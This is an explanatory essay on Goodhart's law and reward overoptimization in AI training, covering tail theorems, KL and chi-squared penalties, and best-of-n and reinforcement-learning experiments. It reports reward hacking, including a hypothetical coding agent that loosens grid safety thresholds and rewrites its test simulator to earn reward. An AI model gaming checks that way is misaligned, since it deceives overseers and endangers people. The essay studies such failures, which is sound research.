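If measures can fail when nobody games them, the simplest possible cause is selection for noise. In October 2019 Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous member of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that this effect did not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about.

Garrabrant illustrated regressional Goodhart with basketball. Height helps, but the best player may be only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well. According to the objection, this is true, but seven-footers are still better on average than people who are 6'3", so a coach who knows only heights should choose the tallest. Height is no worse a guide among very tall people than among others, and using it to choose players does not make it a worse measure. The correlation does fall inside the selected group, but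 on this view that is a technicality. The preferred solution is to reserve the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies.

Manheim replied in a comment that his earlier work, including the paper with Garrabrant, already conceded or addressed many of these points. He wrote that in the paper they connected the regressional case with the tendency of correlated variables to diverge at their extremes, and acknowledged that the adversarial category is less clear than the others. He added that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. His reply does not answer the complaint that noise leaves the measure as good as it was.

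### Why normal distributions never produce a reversal

For normally distributed noise, the objection is right, and the reason is more general than the earlier example with equal variances. When the goal and the measure are jointly normal, the expected goal is a straight-line function of the measure:

expected G = average G + [Cov(G, M) / Var(M)] × (M − average M).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the goal and the measure are positively correlated, the line has a constant upward slope. A stricter threshold raises the average measure of the options that pass, so it also raises their average goal. Shrinkage and a loss of correlation still occur, but no threshold produces a plateau or a reversal.

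The discrepancy does not even have to be independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case in which the two are jointly normal and have a covariance c. Under strong selection, the average goal approaches

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(discrepancy) + 2c),

where m is the threshold. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.25. With c = 0, the options kept have an average goal of about 80% of the threshold. If better options tend to have larger discrepancies, with c = 0.25, this falls to 71%. With c = −0.25 it rises to 100%, because an option with a high score must then be good enough to make up for a discrepancy that tends to count against it. In all three cases the goal keeps growing while the correlation among the selected options tends to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination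 "benign".

They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees a positive slope. Without this assumption, a strongly negative c can make the slope negative, but then the measure is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and anyone with data on both would notice.

This result depends entirely on joint normality, which extends the straight line to every value of the measure. A developer can check the line only where she has data, which does not include the one-in-a-billion options that strong optimization selects.

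### How the tail of the discrepancy decides the outcome

Suppose a publisher has a huge pile of manuscripts, half of them good (G = 1) and half bad (G = 0). A reader gives each a score, which is G plus an error independent of quality. The table compares three readers whose errors have similar spreads. The first reader's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the second's are exponential with an average of 1. The third's follow a *power law*, where the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1.

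| Manuscripts kept | Good ones, normal errors | Good ones, exponential errors | Good ones, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top half | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 73% | 57% |
| Top one in a million | 99.5% | 73% | 51% |

As scores rise, they keep getting more useful if the reader's errors are normal, level off in usefulness if the errors are exponential, and eventually become less useful if the errors follow a power law. To score at least 100, a good manuscript needs an error of at least 99 and a bad one needs an error of at least 100. Under the power law, an error of at least 99 is only 3% more likely than one of at least 100, so a score that high is almost no evidence that a manuscript is good. With normal errors, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one of at least 10,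 so nearly every manuscript that scores at least 10 is good. With exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 at every level, which is why the exponential column doesn't change.

When the task is to select the top half of the manuscripts, the power-law reader looks like the best of the three. A publisher who tested the readers only under such mild selection would hire that reader, who is nearly useless for finding the best manuscript in a million.

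*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal and exponentially distributed, the average goal value of the selected options rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, that average rises, then falls back towards the average of all options, and the measure becomes negatively correlated with the goal among the selected options. This correlation can reach about −0.5 even when the discrepancy is tiny overall.

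If the goal also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the error's, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected options approaches 1 as selection pressure increases, so the measure gets better. This may be the case for an investor looking for companies that will grow a thousandfold, if the real successes are much larger than her forecasting errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turned their results into a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal among all options, one should not keep a smaller fraction than about

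√(1/ρ² − 1).

Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 means keeping the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 means keeping the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure in public life or in AI has a correlation that high, so most selection as practised would break the rule.

The rule rests on assumptions that may not hold. The discrepancy has to be independent of the goal and follow a power law, and the theorem behind the rule describes discrepancies that are very small compared with the goal, which they are not at a correlation of 0.9. The goal also has to be bounded. In an example where the goal follows a power law with a thinner tail than the discrepancy's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the harm began only at about one option in four million, whereas the rule's warning would have come at one in 256. For normal distributions with a correlation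 of 0.99, they found that the loss of correlation becomes serious at about one in 50 billion, and the average goal keeps rising even beyond that. The same correlation can therefore justify very different amounts of selection.

Even where the rule applies, "harmful" means harmful compared with milder selection. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, a better option has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold as a worse one, because it needs less luck. The options that pass are therefore never worse on average than the whole pile. A publisher who insists on the top one in a million loses nearly all the benefit the scores could have given her, but on average she still does no worse than one who picks manuscripts at random. A target can be worse than no target only if the discrepancy depends on the goal.

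### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually don't push the score as high as it will go. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, in the hope that the reward model is accurate for answers like those the starting model already gives. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

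KL = sum over all answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)],

where Q is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and P is the trained model's. Training then aims for a high value of

average score − β × KL,

and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If the two models behave identically, KL is zero. A model that gives only the starting model's best 1% of answers, in the same proportions as before, has a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6.

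Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL doesn't guarantee a good result if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. KL is an average over the trained model's own answers, so an answer that remains rare adds little to it, even if it has become far more common than before.

Suppose errors follow the publisher's power law, so that the starting model gives an answer with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion times. Training it to give such an answer once in a thousand times raises the average error by at least 10, yet KL is only about 0.02. With errors above a million, once in 100,000 answers is enough for the same gain, and KL drops to about 0.0003. Almost all of the model's answers are the same as before, so their average quality has hardly changed. The score can therefore rise without limit while the penalty goes to zero and average quality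 stays where it started. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the first change would have a KL of about 50,000, so the penalty would rule it out.

The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing it then raises the expected quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. They found a similar pattern when they replaced training with a threshold on the score. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the goal grows if the errors are light-tailed and independent, but returns to the average of all options if the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail. This theorem also applies to a puzzling result from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose numerical calculations for a discrepancy with a normally distributed logarithm showed the average goal rising, falling and then rising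 again. If the second rise is real, it can't last, because this kind of discrepancy is heavy-tailed and the goal must eventually return to its average.

The KL theorem shows that such bad models exist close to the starting model, but training will not necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL would more likely both grow, which could still improve quality. They are more worried about methods that hold KL fixed, because the trained model can then raise its score most efficiently by making its rare errors more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

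A developer can also avoid the problem by capping the score. If the publisher treated every score above 2 as a 2, the top group would contain 56% of the manuscripts, 89% of them good, and however hard she selected, she could not choose among them by the size of the error. But she would need to know where to set the cap. Some goals also have heavy tails themselves. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where a capped reward would be the same for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

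### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tried to find out whether the errors have heavy tails in two open reward models: a small one from the OpenAssistant project, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

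The small model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results for Llama's text, because a developer would start from a model that writes sentences.

Samples of this size contain almost no information about one-in-a-million events, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to look for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. It was so unlikely that a model which produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of more than 13, and its average score would rise by about 0.02. With the same KL, a developer could restrict the model to the best one in 600,000 of its ordinary answers. This is the opposite of what a heavy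 tail would produce, which is very high scores at a low KL.

These results are moderately reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and both models are small by current standards. They also measured the tail of the score, whereas the theorems concern the tail of the error, which nobody can measure without knowing the true quality of each answer. A light-tailed score still suggests light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce such a score only if a heavy tail in the quality cancelled them out.

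But this result is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments at OpenAI, in which training against small reward models eventually made answers worse. According to the theory, that should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The errors of OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those of the open models. Kwa and colleagues find it more plausible that the errors depend on quality, because whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse.

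### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

If a reward model gives extra credit for confidence, and confident answers are more often wrong, then its largest errors will occur on bad answers. This can happen even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for very good and very bad options, but for those in between it has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation above 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, because very large errors on these options are more common than equally large values of quality.

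Majka and El-Mhamdi give a more destructive example. The goal is exponential with an average of 1, and the discrepancy has a power-law tail. An option with a low goal value is more likely to have a large discrepancy: the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x, for an option with goal value G, is

exp(−G × (x³ − 1)), for x above 1,

in the version that gives the same power law as the publisher's third reader. The measure looks respectable at first, since its correlation with the goal among all options is 0.65. The figures below follow from the formula.

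| Options kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Top 1.2% | 3.6 |
| Top 0.11% | 1.1 |
| Top one in 3,400 | 0.04 |
| Top one in 8,000 | 0.001 |

The measure would work very well for someone who kept the top 1% of options, but someone a hundred times more selective would end up with almost the worst ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the average goal tends to zero, its lowest possible value. They add that, for a given threshold, it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This seems to contradict the results for independent errors, but a lighter tail also makes a given threshold harder to pass. At the same level of selectivity the difference disappears, because in the limit the average goal roughly equals the fraction of options kept, whatever the tail.

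El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection on the measure becomes stricter. The discrepancy between the measure and the goal averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the heaviness of the discrepancy's tail changes with the goal, and the tail is heaviest for the worst options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a less artificial case, in which an algorithm recommends 100 items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The designer tests 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a model of the user that is correct except that it underestimates this drift. Scores on the model correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest score, 61,099, achieved an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best available version would have achieved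 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it is an instance of dependence that arises from an ordinary modelling mistake, without the user trying to game anything.

In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi look for a causal explanation of the dependence. They distinguish three causal structures that can make a measure diverge from its goal, including the familiar one in which a hidden factor affects both.

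Developers can check for dependence more easily than they can check a tail. They can have careful judges rate a sample of answers and see whether the reward model's errors are larger, or more often positive, for the bad answers. But the check only applies to the range the sample covers, and in the example above a sample of a few hundred options would show almost no sign of the collapse.

### Two meanings of "strong" and "weak"

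El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law differently. In the 2024 paper, the law is *weak* if the correlation among the selected options falls to about zero, and *strong* if it becomes negative. The formal definitions in the 2025 paper use the average goal. The law is weak if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong only if it falls to its minimum.

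| Goal and discrepancy | Average goal under growing pressure | Label in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Label in Majka and El-Mhamdi | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, goal varies more | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign | Shrinkage, loss of correlation |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential discrepancy | Levels off | Weak | Weak | Plateau |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law discrepancy | Rises, then returns to the starting average | Strong | Weak | Reversal |
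| Exponential goal, larger discrepancies for worse options | Rises, then falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong | Reversal |

Kwa and colleagues also call the result in the third row "catastrophic Goodhart", so the same result is labelled strong, weak or catastrophic, depending on the paper. A proof of a "strong Goodhart's law" therefore doesn't necessarily show that the goal ends up below its starting level. In the third row, the goal does not.

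### Omitted features and limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, which is the basis for Neth's example of happiness and beauty, does not use probability distributions. In the model, maximizing a measure takes limited resources away from whatever the measure omits.

Neth's measure counts happiness but not beauty, so the discrepancy is minus the amount of beauty. This is never above zero, so its upper tail is as light as possible, yet maximizing the measure can still lower the goal. The tail theorems for independent errors don't apply because happiness and beauty compete for the same resources, which makes the discrepancy depend on the goal. Such competition is probably the most realistic source of the dependence that a harmful target requires, since almost everything of value takes time, money or space.

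The conclusion assumes that the omitted features compete with the measured ones and that nothing else protects them. If a factory's output depends on its workers' health, maximizing output alone will not reduce their health to the minimum, even though the measure omits it. Developers can often check these assumptions. For example, they can see that caveats and findings compete for space in a short summary. Listing the omitted features is harder, because someone who could list them all would probably have included them in the measure.

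### Whether any measure is safe from hacking

In 2022 Joar Skalse and three co-authors asked which measures are safe whatever the optimizer does. They called a measure *unhackable* with respect to a goal if no change of behaviour raises the measure while lowering the goal. They proved that almost no measure meets this condition when all ways of behaving are possible, including random mixtures. A measure that meets it must rank all ways of behaving exactly as the goal does, unless the measure or the goal is constant, and a constant measure is useless.

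A small example shows why. Suppose a system can bring about three outcomes.

| Outcome | Goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The measure and the goal rank the outcomes in the same order. But a system that always produces B averages 2 on the goal and 1 on the measure, while one that produces A and C equally often averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first system to the second raises the measure and lowers the goal, so the measure is hackable.

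If the system had to choose one outcome and always produce it, the measure would be unhackable. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the system can mix outcomes in any proportion. This is reasonable for language models, which generate text partly at random.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a harmful change exists, and optimization may never make that change. In the example, a system that maximizes the measure always produces C, which is also the best outcome for the goal. Hackability in this sense is so common that it is a poor guide to how much harm to expect, and requiring an unhackable measure is unrealistic.

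### Arguments for a general limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues call for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI, partly because of the theorems about tails and dependence. They argue that without a mathematical description of the discrepancy, a developer can't tell whether it is harmless or will lead to a reversal, or predict where the reversal would begin.

She can't calculate the turning point, but she can't rule out a good outcome either, so her ignorance doesn't make a reversal likely. One source of the discrepancy that Maier and colleagues list is that training stops before it finds the best available solution. This may even help her, because it leaves the measure short of its maximum and so means less optimization pressure. Developers often stop early for that reason. Where people can judge the results, she can also look for the turning point by checking a sample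 of answers against the goal after each stage. Maier and colleagues would reply that some failures are irreversible, so she would find out too late. That is a good reason for caution with systems powerful enough to cause such failures, but it depends on how much harm the failures would do, and the statistics of the discrepancy add little to it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a theorem with a similar implication. It concerns a system that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes, regardless of how it brings them about. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and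 rewrites the simulator, which makes a huge blackout more likely. In this model the danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random could hardly do such damage because its changes would not be accepted.

Marklund and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much information about the goal the measure must contain for the result to be acceptable. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with a certain probability, and the agent can attain only a small fraction of the describable outcomes. Because the designer does not know which ones, her measure has to be right about many more outcomes than the one that occurs. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that the agent can attain one in a million, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The formula requires about 4 million bits, or at least 4 million yes-or-no judgements, which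 would be expensive but possible to collect. They expect real cases to need far more information. Describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, they suggest, and a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. In practice, someone who learns that one blackout was terrible can infer that a similar one would be terrible too. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that this hardly reduces the information required, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. An agent that cannot bring about one exact sequence of events on the grid can usually bring about another much like it. When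 it can, the designer needs to describe far fewer cases. How well a measure generalises to new outcomes matters more than the theorem, and developers can test this, at least for outcomes that people can judge.

The assumption of a perfect optimizer does not fit current practice either. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then leave the system unchanged in use, when it is not explicitly maximizing anything. They prove a more hopeful result for weaker optimizers, which they call "Goldilocks' law". It uses a KL penalty like the one in language model training and holds under a mild condition on the starting behaviour. However little information the designer can provide, some measure and some amount of optimization pressure together do better than the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the goal or the environment. The proof does not identify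 that measure or amount, and the designer would need some way of observing the goal itself to find them.

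## What happens when AI systems are optimized against an imperfect measure

Developers usually cannot observe the goal, but experimenters can choose one that they can observe. They optimize a measure that only approximates this goal, then check how the goal itself has changed. Some of these experiments contain nothing that could react to a target, so they can test whether the goal can get worse as the measure improves without any such reaction.

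### Choosing the best of n answers

*Best-of-n sampling* means having a language model write n answers to a question and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the reward model only ranks the answers and no training takes place.

The same model writes the answers whether n is 1 or 1,000, and it receives no information about the scores. If the chosen answers get worse as n grows, strategic behaviour cannot be the reason.

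Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training against a reward model, does change the model that writes the answers, so a failure that occurred only under it might come from something the model had learned about its scorer. That explanation isn't necessary when the failure occurs under both methods.

Researchers usually express the pressure as KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n there is a formula,

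KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

so the best of 1,000 answers has a KL of 5.9, and the best of 60,000 has a KL of 10.

### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against a small reward model, treating its score as the measure and the gold model's score as the goal.

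Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives these gains, in standard deviations of the gold score:

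| Answers per question | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The peak comes at 147 answers per question. The decline after it is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so a developer would need 24 million answers per question to lose the whole gain.

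Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted accurately when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula cannot hold for every n, because there are only finitely many answers of a given length. With a large enough n, best-of-n sampling would almost always return the same top-scoring answer, and the gold score would stop changing.

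Reinforcement learning used far more KL to get the same effect. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.3, which are also invented values, its curve peaks at a KL of about 20. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. So for a given measured score, the gold score depended fairly little on whether the measured score came from picking answers or from changing the model that wrote them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the failure requires a responder.

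### Larger reward models, more data and larger language models

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less steeply. β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak score for reward models of different sizes. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve it at all.

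The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models. If the gold score fell because the models were skilled at exploiting their scorer, the larger model's score should have fallen sooner. However, Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and both models were much less capable than current ones.

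### Which mechanism caused the fall

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms to interpret the curves. They started from the result that normally distributed noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise had some other distribution or a different mechanism was involved.

They attributed part of the early shortfall to regressional Goodhart. The small model's score rose roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which its slope exceeded α measured how much of the optimization pressure went into selecting noise. They attributed most of β to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model would keep giving higher scores for length even where extra length no longer helps. Causal Goodhart would look much like the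 regressional kind. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may reward length itself, and selection then produces longer answers that are no more informative. They expected no adversarial Goodhart, because the models were too weak to manipulate anything, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

This reading is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. Two fitted numbers cannot distinguish between four mechanisms, and errors that were largest on bad answers would bend the curve in the same way. "Extremal" also has an unusual meaning in the best-of-n case. The best of 60,000 answers comes from the same model as the others, so it is a rare answer rather than a new kind. The reward model's training set was too small to contain many answers that rare.

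### A goal that is itself a model

One riddle in the experiment shows both how selection goes wrong and the limits of the gold model. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the small model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the small model's top answer was about a tornado. It scored this answer much higher than the sponge, but the gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

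The experiment therefore shows what happens when one reward model imitates another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors, which would not show up in the gold score. They also point out that human labels can differ from what people want, for example when an answer only appears good. Performance on the real goal could start to fall earlier or later than the gold score.

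*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, compared an automatic checker with human judgement when the checker accepted an answer only after many attempts. Human experts rechecked samples of the accepted answers, and the more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. AI judges underestimated these errors. This pattern can arise even if the model doesn't exploit the checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, about 8% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If it solves the problem in one attempt out of a thousand, about 91% will be wrong.

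### What later best-of-n work changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of these is relevant to a given question. An optimizer knows nothing about the remaining answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of those it has information about. This gives

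gain in gold score ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM)).

If all answers are relevant, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% increase for 500 times the data. According to the formula, more optimization pressure stops being useful once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model, Aouad and colleagues took up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. These peaks grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about equally well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences or train a language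 model against the reward models.

Their formula sets an upper limit on the gold score, which would explain why the score levels off but not why it then falls. To show that an optimizer can come close to this limit, they use an ideal measure, the best prediction of each gold score that can be made from the comparisons. Maximizing that measure cannot lower the expected gold score. When the gold score falls in practice, the reward model must be predicting it less accurately than its data allow.

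*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) deals with problems whose answers are either right or wrong. It treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. One result is that even normally distributed scores can produce a reversal if the scores of wrong answers vary enough. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the scores of correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

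| Answers kept | Share of all answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Score above 0 | 67% | 63% |
| Score above 2 | 16% | 50% |
| Score above 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Score above 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

Strict selection here does much worse than picking at random, even though no score has a heavy tail. The errors depend on whether the answer is correct, which is the condition for using a target to be worse than having none. *Tail Competition* reports experiments that confirmed its account and offers a way to estimate from the scores alone whether n is already too large.

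*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a checker that only passes or fails answers works almost as if it were perfect when there are few attempts, but that success levels off as attempts increase. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the checker passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Two thirds of the answers that pass are then correct, so a user who takes the first one to pass has at most a 67% chance of success, however many attempts the model makes. The chance is 34% with up to five attempts and 63% with up to twenty.

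### Why reinforcement learning can turn against the goal

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small artificial worlds, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. A standard algorithm, not a language model, computed the best behaviour for a given reward, so nothing in the experiments could have understood the reward. They invented a true reward, mixed it with a second random one to get measures of varying accuracy, and optimized these measures harder step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

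Their explanation is geometric. They describe a behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible behaviours form a region with flat sides.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot has at most 10 hours a day for floors (x) and windows (y). The goal is x + 2y, while the measure is 2x + y. The robot starts at 2 hours on each, so the goal and the measure both equal 6. The fastest way to raise the measure is to add two hours of floors for every hour of windows, which also raises the goal. At 6 hours of floors and 4 of windows, the day is full, the measure is 16 and the goal is 14. After that, the measure can rise only if the robot moves time from windows to floors. When it spends all 10 hours on floors, the measure is 20 and the goal has dropped to 10.

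The goal can start to fall when optimization reaches a limit and has to move along it. Whether it falls depends on the angle between the directions in which the goal and the measure increase fastest. In the example, this angle is 37 degrees. If the goal had been 3x + 2y, only 7 degrees from the measure, moving along the limit would have raised it from 26 to 30.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this. The developer states the largest angle she thinks possible and stops once the measure's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below

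sin(largest angle) × (steepest possible gain).

For the robot, the steepest gain is 2.24 and the gain along the limit is 0.71. If the largest possible angle is 37 degrees, the threshold is 1.34. The gain along the limit is below that, so she stops at 6 and 4, just before the goal's value starts to fall. If she can rule out angles above 7 degrees, the threshold drops to 0.28 and she carries on. But if the goal is 3x + 2y and she can only rule out angles above 37 degrees, she stops too early and gets 26 instead of 30. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment.

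The 19.3% figure depends on the worlds and rewards that Karwowski and colleagues chose, so it does not measure how often reversals happen in practice. But the result shows that a reversal can occur without noise, heavy tails or a learned reward model. The algorithm only had to reach a limit and give up one thing for another, much as the teacher gave up other lessons for exam preparation.

### Keeping a system near where the measure worked

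In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they thought this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a different penalty, based on a new definition of reward hacking. They call a measure *r-correlated* if its correlation with the goal is r in the situations that the starting behaviour leads to, even if it is wildly wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a measure leaves the goal lower than it was at the start. By this definition, the cleaning robot did not hack its reward, because the goal started at 6 and ended at 10.

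Their penalty uses the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared),

χ² = sum over all behaviours of P²/Q, minus 1,

where Q is how common a behaviour was at the start and P how common it is now. This punishes rare behaviour that becomes common far more heavily than KL does. If a one-in-a-trillion answer becomes a one-in-a-thousand answer, the KL barely changes, but χ² rises to about a million.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and trained systems for the worst goal consistent with a given r. They proved that, in units of standard deviations,

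gain in goal ≥ r × (gain in measure) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in measure)²).

If r = 0.6 and the measure rises by 1, the smallest possible change in behaviour gives a χ² of 1, and the goal rises by at least 0.6. If χ² is 1.5, the guaranteed gain in the goal is only 0.03. If χ² is 4, the goal may fall by as much as 0.79. The same measured gain is therefore much stronger evidence that the goal has improved when behaviour has changed little.

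Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and tomato watering, and on a language model. Their systems did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. The worst-case result is not very surprising, because they optimized for the worst case. They also excluded from the worst-case scores any runs that reached situations the starting behaviour never reached, where the measure is least reliable. Nobody has a principled way to choose r when the goal is unknown.

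Combining several reward models into an ensemble has helped less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more cautious form of best-of-n, cites earlier evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Liu and colleagues found only a limited improvement from an ensemble in their language model test. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh human feedback during training should help, because each new reward model is trained on the system's current answers. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and left testing this to later work.

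### Recent training runs

Developers increasingly reward answers with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on such rewards and tested them on separate benchmarks. In its medical run, the rubric score and the benchmark score rose together until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2%. The rubric score later rose to 72%, while the benchmark score fell to about 28% by step 600. In a science run, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak. Because the benchmarks differ from the training questions, part of the decline may come from the models specialising in those questions.

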